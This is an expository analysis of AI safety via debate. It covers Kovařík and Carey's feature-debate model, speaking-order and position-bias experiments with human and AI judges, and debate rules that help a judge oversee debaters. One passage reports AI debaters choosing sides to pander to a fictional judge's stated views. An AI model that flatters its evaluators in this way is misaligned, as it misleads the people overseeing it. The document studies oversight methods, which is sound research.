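The size of the number is the strength of the argument. An argument of strength 2 in favor of the car is based on a fact that is about 7.4 times (e²) as common among cars that last as among cars that don't. Because the arguments are conditionally independent, each one's number is the same whatever the judge has heard before, so the judge can add the numbers together.

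Suppose the judge starts at 0.5. Three facts favor the car, with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, and two count against it, with strengths 1.5 and 1. Everything else is irrelevant. In a two-round debate, each side reports its two strongest facts, and the judge's log-odds and belief develop as follows:

| | 1st argument | 2nd argument | 3rd argument | 4th argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High side speaks first | 2 (0.88) | 0.5 (0.62) | 1.5 (0.82) | 0.5 (0.62) |
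| Low side speaks first | −1.5 (0.18) | 0.5 (0.62) | −0.5 (0.38) | 0.5 (0.62) |

The judge's belief takes a different path in each row but ends at 0.62 in both. The final beliefs match in every debate with independent evidence. If the high side always reports the fact with the highest number still available, the 2N reported facts include the N highest numbers on the list, and the other N can't add up to less than the N lowest. The low side can hold the total down to the same sum by always reporting the fact with the lowest number still available. Neither plan depends on who speaks first, so L = U.

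Kovařík and Carey conclude that such a debate has only one optimal answer, which is 0.62 here. They assume that the strengths are bounded and that each side has a strongest set of N arguments, which rules out cases like the endless line of ever more reliable witnesses. The coin toss is no longer needed, because both debaters would answer 0.62 even if they knew the speaking order.

In the parcel debate, the effect of reporting one transfer depends on whether the judge has heard of the other, so a debater gains by waiting to see what the opponent reports. Waiting gives no advantage when the evidence is independent.

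The five facts about the car add up to log-odds of 1.0, so the true answer is 0.73 and the debate error is 0.11, even though the bounds meet. In log-odds, the error is the unreported evidence on one side minus the unreported evidence on the other, which here is a single fact of strength 0.5. A third round would remove the error, because the high side would report that fact and the low side would have only an irrelevant one left. Three rounds are enough to cover all five relevant facts because each side reports the ones in its favor.

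### Stopping early and bounding what is left

When the evidence is independent, the judge can also stop before the last round if both debaters present their arguments from strongest to weakest. No later argument from a debater can then be stronger than its latest one, so a debater whose latest argument had strength s can add at most m × s over the m remaining rounds. The judge can stop once the losing side can no longer move the belief past the midpoint between the two answers, because the winner can't change after that.

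For example, if the debaters defend 1 and 0, the midpoint is a belief of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. If the log-odds are 3 after four of at most ten rounds, and the low side's latest argument had strength 0.4, its six remaining arguments can lower the log-odds by at most 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The high side will therefore win, and the judge can stop. More rounds could still change the final belief and the size of the payoffs that depend on it.

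Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters present their strongest arguments first. In a debate of fixed length, a debater gains nothing from this, since the total is the same in any order. With the stopping rule, a debater has a reason to do it, because a losing debater who opens with weak arguments may never get to use the strong ones.

If the judge also knows that the question depends on at most K features, the same reasoning limits the debate error. After N rounds, at most K − 2N relevant features remain, and none is stronger than the stronger of the two debaters' last arguments. The error is largest when they all favor one side. For the car, K is 5, N is 2, and both last arguments had strength 1, so the true log-odds lie within 1 of 0.5 and the true answer is between 0.38 and 0.82.

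The count K − 2N is right only if every argument concerned a relevant feature. If the low side had only one relevant fact to report and used its other turn on an irrelevant feature, two relevant features would remain unheard instead of one. The safe count is K minus the number of relevant features the judge has heard about.

### Surveys and lists of pros and cons

Kovařík and Carey suggest that assuming independent evidence is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, as in choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire results from separate respondents. Surveys do fit the assumption well, but they also show that a debate can achieve little when the evidence is independent.

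Suppose 1,000 owners of the same model of car answer a questionnaire, and 600 report a reliable car and 400 an unreliable one. Each response shifts the judge's log-odds by 0.1. In a ten-round debate, the high side reports ten satisfied owners and the low side ten dissatisfied ones, so the responses cancel and the judge stays at 0.5. The full survey has 200 more favorable responses than unfavorable ones, which gives log-odds of 20, so the true answer is almost exactly 1. In a longer debate, the belief would not move until round 401, when the low side ran out of dissatisfied owners. Twenty responses drawn at random would typically include about twelve favorable ones and take the judge to 0.60, so here the judge would learn more from a random sample than from two ideal debaters. The bound on unheard evidence is too loose to help, since the 980 remaining responses could shift the log-odds by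 up to 98.

Pros and cons are often not independent. Three reviews that praise a car may all repeat one press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how strongly three agreeing reports from one source support a claim when each report is right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The last column gives the correct belief for a judge who starts at 0.5.

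| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

A judge who wrongly treats the reports as independent ends with a belief of 0.86 in every row. Because this judge still adds up the arguments, L still equals U, and holding the debate in both speaking orders would not reveal the mistake.

Speaking order also need not matter when facts depend on each other, provided the judge understands the dependence. If repetition only weakens a side's own further arguments, each side still has a best set of N facts and can get them all reported whether it speaks first or second. Order can matter when one side's fact changes the value of the other side's, as when a warranty makes an engine fault harmless.

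Without information about sources, a judge can't correct for double counting. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can be right both when the second report is a copy of the first and when it is independent confirmation, since the two cases look identical. In a debate, the opponent could point out the common source. But that fact changes the value of the other side's arguments, so the values are no longer additive and L = U is no longer guaranteed.

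Even with full information, AI judges differ in how well they allow for shared sources. Shao and colleagues told four models exactly how the reports arose and how dependent they were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. An instruction to count each source only once made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent.

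A judge must also carry its earlier log-odds forward in full when it hears something new. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that nine language models gave their earlier log-odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65 on arithmetic questions where a tool or user proposed an answer. A Bayesian would give them a weight of 1. If a debate judge used a weight of 0.5 at every argument, its belief after one round about the car would be 0.38 with the high side speaking first (log-odds 0.5 × 2 − 1.5) and 0.78 with the low side first. L and U would be 0.4 apart, even though the evidence would be the same as before.

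More capable models may come closer to the ideal. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), the correlation between models' updates and those Bayes' rule requires rose with model size and benchmark performance. This is weak evidence that their arguments would add up, though, because a model whose updates were all half the required size would still have a perfect correlation.

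### One digit at a time

A single argument may convey only part of a feature, such as the city a person lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature as a binary number and letting each argument reveal one digit. If a feature's value is 0.75, or 0.11 in binary, the first digit places it in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and the second places it in the upper half of what remains. Debaters must reveal each feature's digits in order, and they still can't lie.

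A feature can have infinitely many digits, so a debate may never fully reveal even one. The debate can still come close to the truth if the later features matter little. Kovařík and Carey require the true answer to be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that it can't change faster than some fixed rate as the features change. They write the constant in this condition as L, but C avoids confusion with the max–min value. In their version, changing feature i by an amount d changes the true answer by at most

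C × d / 2ⁱ.

The first feature can therefore shift the answer by at most C/2, the second by C/4, the third by C/8, and so on. Together they can shift it by at most C.

One debater can limit the error without any help, by revealing digits in a fixed pattern:

1. It reveals one digit of feature 1, then one digit each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and continues in this way. After n such passes it has made 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 arguments, one per round.
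2. The judge now knows n digits of feature 1, n − 1 digits of feature 2, and so on down to one digit of feature n. Feature i is uncertain by at most 1/2ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹. Its weight of 1/2ⁱ turns this into an uncertainty of at most C/2ⁿ⁺¹ in the answer, the same for each of the first n features. Together they contribute Cn/2ⁿ⁺¹.
3. The judge may know nothing about the features after n. Their weights add up to 1/2ⁿ, so they contribute at most 2C/2ⁿ⁺¹.

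In every world that the judge still considers possible, the answer therefore lies within

C(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹

of the truth, and so does the judge's average over those worlds. If the opponent has already revealed a digit in the pattern, the debater moves on to the next one, and the uncertainty only gets smaller. The high side can use this plan to stop the belief from ending further below the truth, and the low side can use it to stop the belief from ending further above. Both can do so in either speaking order, so L and U both lie within this distance of the truth.

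| Rounds | Digits known of features 1, 2, 3, … | Bound from the proof | Rate stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75C | 0.5C |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0.5C | 0.5C |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.31C | 0.25C |
| 10 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.19C | 0.13C |

Progress is slow because the debater has to divide its arguments among more and more features. If each argument revealed a whole feature, the debater could reveal features 1 to N in N rounds, and the error would be at most C/2ᴺ, or about 0.001C after ten rounds.

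The last column comes from Kovařík and Carey's statement that the error is at most C/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. Their proof correctly derives the bound C(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, but its last step replaces n/2ⁿ with 1/2ⁿ, so it doesn't establish the stated rate for every N. The stated rate still holds from 66 rounds on, because the correct bound is at least as strong there.

However, the stated rate is false for a one-round debate. The following counterexample is not in the paper. Suppose the true answer is half of feature 1 plus a quarter of feature 2 plus an eighth of feature 3, so that C = 1. All three features are 1, or 0.111… in binary, so the true answer is 0.875. The judge considers this extremely unlikely and expects one of three other worlds, all equally likely. In each, a different feature is 0.5 and the other two are 0. The high side's best opening is the first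 digit of feature 1, which is 1. Of the three expected worlds, this leaves only the one where feature 1 is 0.5, because 0.5 also begins with a 1 in binary. The low side replies with a digit of an irrelevant feature. The judge ends near 0.25, the answer in the remaining expected world, so the error is about 0.625, which is more than the stated 0.5 but less than 0.75.

Kovařík and Carey chose the weights 1/2ⁱ for convenience. Other known weights also give a bound, but it may be loose. If the question is about the average of 1,000 survey answers, each scaled from 0 to 1, every answer has a weight of 1/1,000. A debater who reveals ten whole answers then guarantees only that the error is at most 0.99.

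Questions about location or measurement come closer to the favorable case. If the question is how long someone's commute will be, the city usually matters more than the street, and the street more than the house number. A river with no bridge nearby would break this pattern, because moving the house one street could add an hour. The parcel question has this problem at every transfer, since any one of them can reverse the answer. With four transfers, the last has a weight of 1/16, so C must be at least 16. The bound after ten rounds is then 3, which excludes nothing because no two answers differ by more than 1.

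## Measured effects of speaking order on human and AI judges

The judge in feature debate ignores the order of arguments, so speaking second helps only because the debater can choose a reply after hearing the opponent. Real judges read a transcript from top to bottom and may also favor whichever side appears first or last. Reversing the speaking order in an experiment therefore changes both who can reply last and where each side's arguments appear in the transcript.

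These effects can hide each other. Suppose debaters X and Y defend fixed answers to many questions. In some debates they argue simultaneously, and the experimenter decides whose argument to print first. In others they take turns, and the transcript follows the speaking order. The invented figures below are X's share of wins:

| | X appears first | X appears second |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous arguments | 60% | 50% |
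| Taking turns | 45% | 65% |

In the simultaneous debates, appearing first is worth 10 percentage points. Taking turns keeps the same page order but lets the second side reply, which is worth 15 points to that side. An experimenter who ran only the turn-taking debates would see X gain 20 points from speaking second, and would not learn that the judge prefers the side that appears first. If replying were worth only 5 points, X would win 55% of the turn-taking debates in either order, and the experimenter would find no effect of speaking order.

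### AI debaters taking turns

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates in both formats. Four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

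Each of the six pairings of models held 290 turn-taking debates, two per question, with each model opening once. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145, and 163 wins would be statistically significant at the 5% level. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. In a further breakdown in the appendix, the second debater's estimated win rate is above 50% in every matchup, although Carro and colleagues describe only "several" of the confidence intervals as excluding 50%.

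However, the opener in each turn-taking debate chose its side instead of being assigned one at random. It first read a description of the judge, and the second debater had to take whichever side it didn't choose. The experimenters wrote these descriptions to conflict with the opener's own beliefs, to test whether models would pander to a judge. For a model that believed in doing one's duty, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that the description favored. But the actual judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective.

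Openers therefore often argued against their own beliefs to please a fictional judge. This probably weakened their arguments, since Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The actual judge also had strong leanings. Over the 12 turn-taking debates on a question, it gave the same answer 85.9% of the time on average. If its moral views resembled the debaters', the opener often had to defend the answer it disliked. The second debater could then win most debates even if replying last gave no advantage.

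The effect of speaking order is easier to isolate when the two models choose opposite sides. If o3 chooses to defend "yes" and GPT-4o chooses "no", each model keeps its side in both debates and only the opener changes. If both models choose "yes", the opener defends "yes" both times, so the effect of speaking first can't be separated from the effect of defending "yes". Counting only the debates in which the models chose opposite sides would show how much of the second debater's advantage remains.

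Comparing the two formats can't settle the matter either, because they differ in how the debaters got their sides as well as in who could reply. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question. The debaters' rankings did change with the format. On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, GPT-4o came last when the models took turns (−60, against −54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash) but scored well above Gemini when they argued simultaneously (−35 against −88).

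### People judging detective debates

Human judges seem to lean the other way, toward the side that speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story without seeing the story itself. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

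In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon or extra length. The difference was even larger among the 72 people who read debates without tricks. Of these, 75% were right when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Overall, 71% chose the first speaker.

The experiment's weakness is that it used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The table shows accuracy on each story for the 242 human participants who explained their choice and for six language models that judged the debates without tricks.

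| Story | Truthful side spoke | People who were right | AI judges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 5 of 6 |

Four stories are too few for differences between them to average out, although Liu and colleagues argue that they balanced the speaking order because the truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the stories differ in difficulty and order has no effect, a random assignment has a one-in-six chance of putting the truthful side first in the two easiest stories. Their reported significance level, below 0.001, does not account for this because they treated the 369 participants as independent tests of speaking order.

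The stories differed in how many participants relied on physical evidence. Of the 56 who based their verdict on it, 77% were right, and 53 had read about the missing quarterback or the necklace. In the necklace story, where the telltale clue is a set of heel marks in a carpet, 85% of the participants who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others.

Some evidence also suggests that the briefcase and trophy stories were not simply harder. Readers of the original mysteries had voted on whether each suspect was guilty. They judged the culprit guilty by 1,161 votes to 156 in the trophy story, 830 to 435 in the briefcase story, and only 1,040 to 742 in the necklace story. The AI judges also did slightly better when the truthful side spoke second (8 correct verdicts out of 12, against 5 out of 12). Neither comparison is decisive, because readers of the full story had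 clues that a short debate may leave out, and the debates that AI judges find difficult may differ from those that people do. A first-speaker advantage among people is plausible, but confirming it would require running each story in both orders.

Even if the advantage is real, it is little evidence of the value of replying last. Each debate had six turns. The debaters recounted facts in the first two and made their accusations in the next two, with instructions not to answer the opponent. Only the last two turns were rebuttals, and those responded to a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation rather than its actual wording. The second speaker therefore had almost no chance to adapt. The experiment mainly tested the effect of reading order, so its result is closer to the case of the anchored judge, where speaking first can be an advantage.

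In the four debates without tricks, the AI judges chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, so they did not share the participants' preference. Four debates are too few to establish a general difference between people and AI, but they show why results from one kind of judge may not apply to another.

### The same arguments in both orders

Experimenters can isolate the effect of page position by changing only the order in which the judge sees the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) did this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates wrote arguments for both parties, and AI judges decided the cases.

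The arguments stayed the same, so nobody gained a chance to reply. However, Suttle and Lillis chose cases in which at least one human judge had dissented. These cases have no agreed correct verdict, so the experiment can't show whether one order leads to better decisions. Any position bias may also be smaller when one side has a much stronger case.

AI judges can be very sensitive to order when they compare texts outside a debate. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed which summary they chose in 24% of pairs for the least sensitive model and 53% for the most sensitive.

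A small overall preference for one position can hide large effects on individual questions. On 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the answer it saw first. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with chance. Yet both models showed a significant position bias on 24 questions. GPT-4.1-mini apparently favored the first answer on some questions and the second on others, so its biases largely canceled out.

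One way to test a judge for a pure position preference is to show it two copies of the same text. AI judges in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) called every such comparison a tie, but order affected their verdicts when only one text displayed citations. A judge can therefore pass this test and still be sensitive to order when the texts differ, as they always do in a debate.

### How experimenters balance the order

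Many experimenters only want to stop speaking order from distorting their results. In their 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues could show each debate in both orders because the debaters argued simultaneously, so neither argument in a round responded to the other. In a turn-taking debate, swapping the arguments would put replies before the statements they answer, so the experimenter has to hold a new debate with the other side opening. This produces new arguments, which adds random variation.

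Order also matters when several AI judges discuss a verdict, since each reads what the others have written. Carro and colleagues listed the judges' comments in one order in the first round and reversed it in the second, so every judge had the same average position. They also randomized the positions of judges with true and false prior beliefs.

Balancing the speaking order makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the judge less biased. In a balanced experiment, a judge who always chose the side that appeared first would be right half the time, just like a judge who guessed. The two accuracy figures from the detective debates, 63% and 41%, average 52%, which is close to chance and hides the 22-point difference between them. Experimenters who already have results for both orders can report them separately without running more debates.

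### Groups that debate without a judge

In another common format, several AI agents discuss a question and then vote on the answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested ten combinations of models, each with one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. Each group answered the same 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it speaking last.

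To measure influence, Xu and colleagues looked at questions that the stronger and weaker agents answered differently when working alone. When the group settled on one of those two answers, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy on all questions was 68.8% with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last.

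The comparison is well controlled because the questions and models were the same in both orders. But these agents can change their answers, and only the first speaker answers before reading anyone else's view. The first speaker can therefore win by persuading the other agents, whereas in AI debate each debater keeps defending its answer and only the judge can be persuaded.

Deference seems to explain part of the effect. When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger agent to be less agreeable, it regained 9.6 of the 21 percentage points of influence it lost by speaking last. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

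They contrast their finding with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who rearranged views that agents had written independently and found that later views had more influence. An early speaker can thus gain by shaping what the others write, even if readers give more weight to whatever comes last.

### What it would take to measure L and U

None of these experiments measures L or U, which are values of the judge's belief. Most of them record which side won instead. If the belief ends at 0.55 in one order and 0.95 in the other, the same side wins both times, although the two beliefs are 0.4 apart. If it ends at 0.49 in one order and 0.51 in the other, the winner changes, although the beliefs are almost equal. To estimate the bounds, an experimenter would have to assign the debaters opposite answers, have them debate the same question in both orders, and ask the judge for a probability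 each time.

The debaters would also have to argue nearly as well as possible. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the debaters followed written instructions and had no training against the judge. Weak play by either side can push the final belief outside the range from L to U.

With trainable debaters, an experimenter could estimate each bound from above and below. Suppose the high side opens. The experimenter fixes the high side's strategy and trains the low side against it. If the low side never gets the final belief below 0.3, the high side can apparently guarantee 0.3, so L is at least about 0.3. The experimenter also fixes a low-side strategy and trains the high side against it. If the belief never rises above 0.4, L is at most about 0.4. The same procedure with the low side opening gives an estimate of U. These estimates depend on how well the opponents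 are trained, because a better opponent might push the belief past either limit.

An experimenter could calculate an AI judge's max–min and min–max values exactly in a small artificial debate. The experimenter could write 20 true statements about a case and let the debaters take turns choosing from them, without repeats, for two rounds. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 possible sequences of four statements. The judge could state its belief after each sequence, and backward induction would then give both values. Max–min might be higher than min–max, because the judge may be sensitive to order.

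The same data would separate the two effects of speaking second. Each set of four statements appears in 24 orders, and replacing the judge's 24 beliefs with their average creates an order-independent judge, for whom L can't exceed U. Any remaining gap between the bounds comes from the chance to reply, and the change from their original values shows the effect of the judge's sensitivity to order. The experimenter should ask for each belief several times, because a debater who picks the highest of many noisy numbers will tend to pick one that is too high by chance, which would distort both bounds.

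## Judges who read arguments strategically, and debates with challenges

The judge in feature debate takes every revealed fact at face value, and the debaters can only reveal facts. A judge who asks why a debater chose one fact over another can learn more from the same arguments. If debaters can also make claims and challenge each other's claims, one fact may be enough to settle a question that would otherwise take a thousand facts.

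### A judge who can hear only two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies which rules of debate help a judge most when time is short. One of its examples compares two television channels. For each of the five weekdays, an expert has written a report naming the channel with the better programs. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports, but the judge hasn't seen any of them. The judge wants to choose the channel that won more days but has time for only two reports.

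Debaters can cite only reports that favor their own channel, and they can't lie about them. A debater who must speak but has no such report loses. Either channel may have won on each of the five days, so there are 32 possible states, and a mistake counts the same in every state.

The judge from feature debate would do badly here. Unless one channel won all five days, this judge's belief returns to ½ after one report from each side. L and U are both ½ in those 30 states, so a judge who has to name a winner can only guess. If a guess counts as half a mistake, the total is 15 mistakes.

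Glazer and Rubinstein's judge instead announces a rule before the debate, stating who speaks when and which arguments win. Suppose only Alice speaks, and she cites two reports. If any two reports are enough for her to win, the judge is wrong in all ten states where channel A won exactly two days. A better rule requires either two reports from Monday to Wednesday, or the reports from both Thursday and Friday. Any three days include such a pair, so Alice never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly only in the four states where channel A won one of the accepted pairs of days and no other day. No other one-speaker rule makes fewer mistakes.

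If both debaters cite one report at the same time, the lowest possible total is five mistakes. One rule that achieves this arranges the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets Bob win if his day is next to Alice's. If channel A won only Monday and Tuesday, Bob can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but he doesn't know which day Alice will cite, so he wins only half the time. The debaters face a guessing game like this in ten states, and each adds half a mistake to the total.

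The best rule has Alice cite one report and Bob answer with another:

| Alice cites | Bob wins if he answers with | Alice can win this way if channel A won |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

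The judge errs in only three cases. Two are mistakes in Alice's favor, when channel A won only Monday and Tuesday or only Wednesday and Thursday. In the third, channel A won Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but Alice loses because whichever of those days she cites, Bob can answer with Tuesday or Thursday.

The last column shows why taking turns helps. When Alice cites Tuesday, she is in effect claiming that Wednesday and Friday favor her too, since Bob would win if either favored him. The judge therefore learns about three days from her one report. A sole speaker would have to cite all three. In a simultaneous debate, Bob wouldn't know which claim to attack.

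### Why no rule makes fewer than three mistakes

Alice has five possible openings, so the last column can contain at most five winning sets of days. A set of two days causes one mistake, because Alice also wins when channel A won only those two days. But it covers three of the ten states in which channel A won exactly three days, while a set of three days covers only one.

- With no sets of two, five sets of three cover at most five of the ten states, which leaves five mistakes.
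- With one set of two, the sets cover at most 3 + 4 = 7 states. The three uncovered states and the set of two make four mistakes.
- With two sets of two, the sets cover at most 6 + 3 = 9 states, so there are at least 1 + 2 = 3 mistakes.
- Three or more sets of two already cost three mistakes.

A winning set containing only one day would by itself cause five mistakes. The minimum for a debate in turns is therefore three mistakes, compared with four with one speaker and five with simultaneous arguments, so every optimal rule is sequential.

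The judge still has to choose the rule well. If Bob heard Alice first but the judge kept the circle rule, Alice would win only with three days in a row. She would wrongly lose in five states, and the total would still be five.

### When the earlier argument wins

If Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, Alice wins, because only Tuesday counts as an answer to Monday. If she cites Wednesday and he answers with Monday, she also wins, because only Thursday counts as an answer to Wednesday. Of these two reports, the one cited first decides the debate, although both carry the same weight.

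Every optimal rule has at least two pairs of days where neither day answers the other. A set of two days gives Bob one winning answer and a set of three gives him two, so an optimal rule has at most eight winning answers, while five days form ten pairs. Two days can also answer each other. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, points out that Thursday and Friday do so under the rule in the table, so whichever is raised second wins.

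This judge is therefore not order-independent, by design. Glazer and Rubinstein don't consider testing the verdict in both speaking orders, but the result is easy to work out. If Bob opens and the judge applies the same table with the roles exchanged, the verdict changes in six states: the three listed above and the three with the channels swapped. In each of them, one order gives the right verdict and the other the wrong one. A verdict that stays the same in both orders is therefore always correct, which is not true in feature debate. However, the test takes four arguments, and with three the judge could instead ask Alice for three days that channel A won.

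The first speaker wins in four of the six states, so the second speaker's advantage in feature debate does not carry over to this judge.

### What a reply gives away

A judge who had not announced a rule could still arrive at the one in the table by reasoning about the debaters' choices. Suppose Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. He would have answered with Tuesday if he could, so channel A must have won Tuesday too. Channel A has then won two of the three known days, with Thursday and Friday unknown, so the chance that it won the week is 0.75. If Bob answers with Tuesday instead, the chance is only 0.2, because Alice would have chosen a safer opening if she had one. In both cases the judge does best by following the table.

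Glazer and Rubinstein show that this is an equilibrium, in which neither the debaters nor the judge would gain by acting differently, but there are others. In one they call particularly natural, Alice cites the first day that favors her, Bob cites the next day that favors him, and the judge assumes that any day a debater skipped favored the opponent. This judge also reads the arguments strategically but makes seven mistakes. Announcing a rule in advance helps because it settles how everyone will interpret a reply.

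People seem to read meaning into which argument a debater picks. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would be the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Amsterdam, and the students could cite one city where it was improving. Of 62 students, 78% found Brussels the most persuasive choice, ahead of cities on other continents. The surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call them preliminary, but the results fit the idea that skipping the obvious reply looks like a concession.

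Real judges would struggle to use the table, because nothing about the days explains why Friday should be the answer to Tuesday. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore look at a rule that is easy to state. The debate is about five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere, and the second speaker must answer the first speaker's city with another from the same group. This rule produces seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to cite two cities from the same group produces only four. The advantage of taking turns can therefore disappear when the rule has to be simple.

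Taking turns can also help a side that isn't right. Blanchenay describes a model by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin in which two debaters bid for a listener's two units of attention. One proposal takes one unit to explain and the other takes both. If the debaters bid for the units one at a time, the simple proposal always wins, because its opponent would have to win two costly contests in a row and gives up. If they bid for both at once, the simple proposal wins three times out of four. Neither proposal is better in this model, so the listener gains nothing from the simple one's advantage.

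### Rules for larger debates

Heckett and Conitzer use announced rules to find out which side has more evidence. In their minimum-wage example, the politician believes that 32 historical cases support one economist and 8 support the other, but doesn't know which economist has more. Both can easily submit the required four cases, so a judge who takes the cases at face value learns nothing from them.

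The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify. Heckett and Conitzer's general method works in the same way:

1. The judge considers every possible submission of four cases and marks about 0.45% of them at random for each economist.
2. A marked submission beats an unmarked one.
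3. For every pair of marked submissions, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win.

The stronger side can make 35,960 different submissions, of which about 162 are marked. The weaker side can make only 70, and usually none of them is marked. If one is marked, each of the stronger side's marked submissions has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

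The stronger side needs to know what its opponent could submit. If the economists don't know each other's evidence, the judge can instead rank all possible submissions at random and pick the side whose submission ranks higher. The weaker side then has the top-ranked submission with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

The same method would help with the survey of 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied car owners, where ten rounds of feature debate left the judge at 0.5. If each side submitted ten responses and the judge ranked every possible set of ten at random, the satisfied side would win about 98% of the time. But that side would have to search more than 10²¹ sets to find its best one. If both sides could search only the same number of sets, neither would have an advantage.

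These error bounds also require the right side to have many more arguments than the wrong one. If one of the ten bolts is loose, nine facts favor the wrong answer, so the condition fails. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, for debates in general, deciding whether a rule without mistakes exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Their bounds also don't automatically extend to debates in which Alice and Bob take turns. A complete plan for Bob includes replies to things Alice never says. If two plans differ only in those replies, the judge can't tell them apart, so it can't reward one and punish the other. In a simultaneous debate, the judge can set the result for every pair of submissions separately.

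### Claims that an opponent can challenge

The television debate becomes much easier if Alice can make a claim without proving it. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a rule under which she names three days, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them went to channel B. The judge hears at most one report and never makes a mistake.

A reader of Kovařík and Carey's paper argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that feature debate leaves out this kind of challenge. In the original proposal, a short debate can stand in for an enormous tree of arguments because the debaters follow only the line on which they disagree. The reader thought that with revealed facts alone, a fast judge could settle only the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a reasonable time without debaters, rather than all those in PSPACE.

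Feature debate needs ten rounds to establish that all ten bolts are tight. With challenges, if Bob says that some bolt is loose, Alice can ask him which one. He has to name a bolt, and the judge checks it and finds it tight.

Asking for a name may be harder than the original yes-or-no question, so a debate might not allow it. Alice can then find the disputed bolt by repeated halving:

1. She asks Bob whether bolts 1 to 5 are all tight, and whether bolts 6 to 10 are. If he says yes to both, he contradicts himself.
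2. Suppose he says that 6 to 10 are not all tight. She asks the same about 6 to 8 and about 9 and 10.
3. They continue with a group that Bob says contains a loose bolt, until only one bolt is left. The judge checks that bolt.

Narrowing K features down to one takes at most log₂ K halvings, rounded up. That is at most four halvings for ten bolts, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million. Kovařík and Carey's judge can already check one feature, so the only addition is a requirement that debaters answer each other's questions.

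Halving also works for the parcel with four possible transfers, where three rounds of feature debate could leave the judge 99% sure of the wrong office. Suppose Bob says that an odd number of transfers happened and Alice says an even number. Then they must also disagree about the number in either the first two or the last two. They split a disputed pair to find a single transfer they disagree about, and the judge checks whether it happened.

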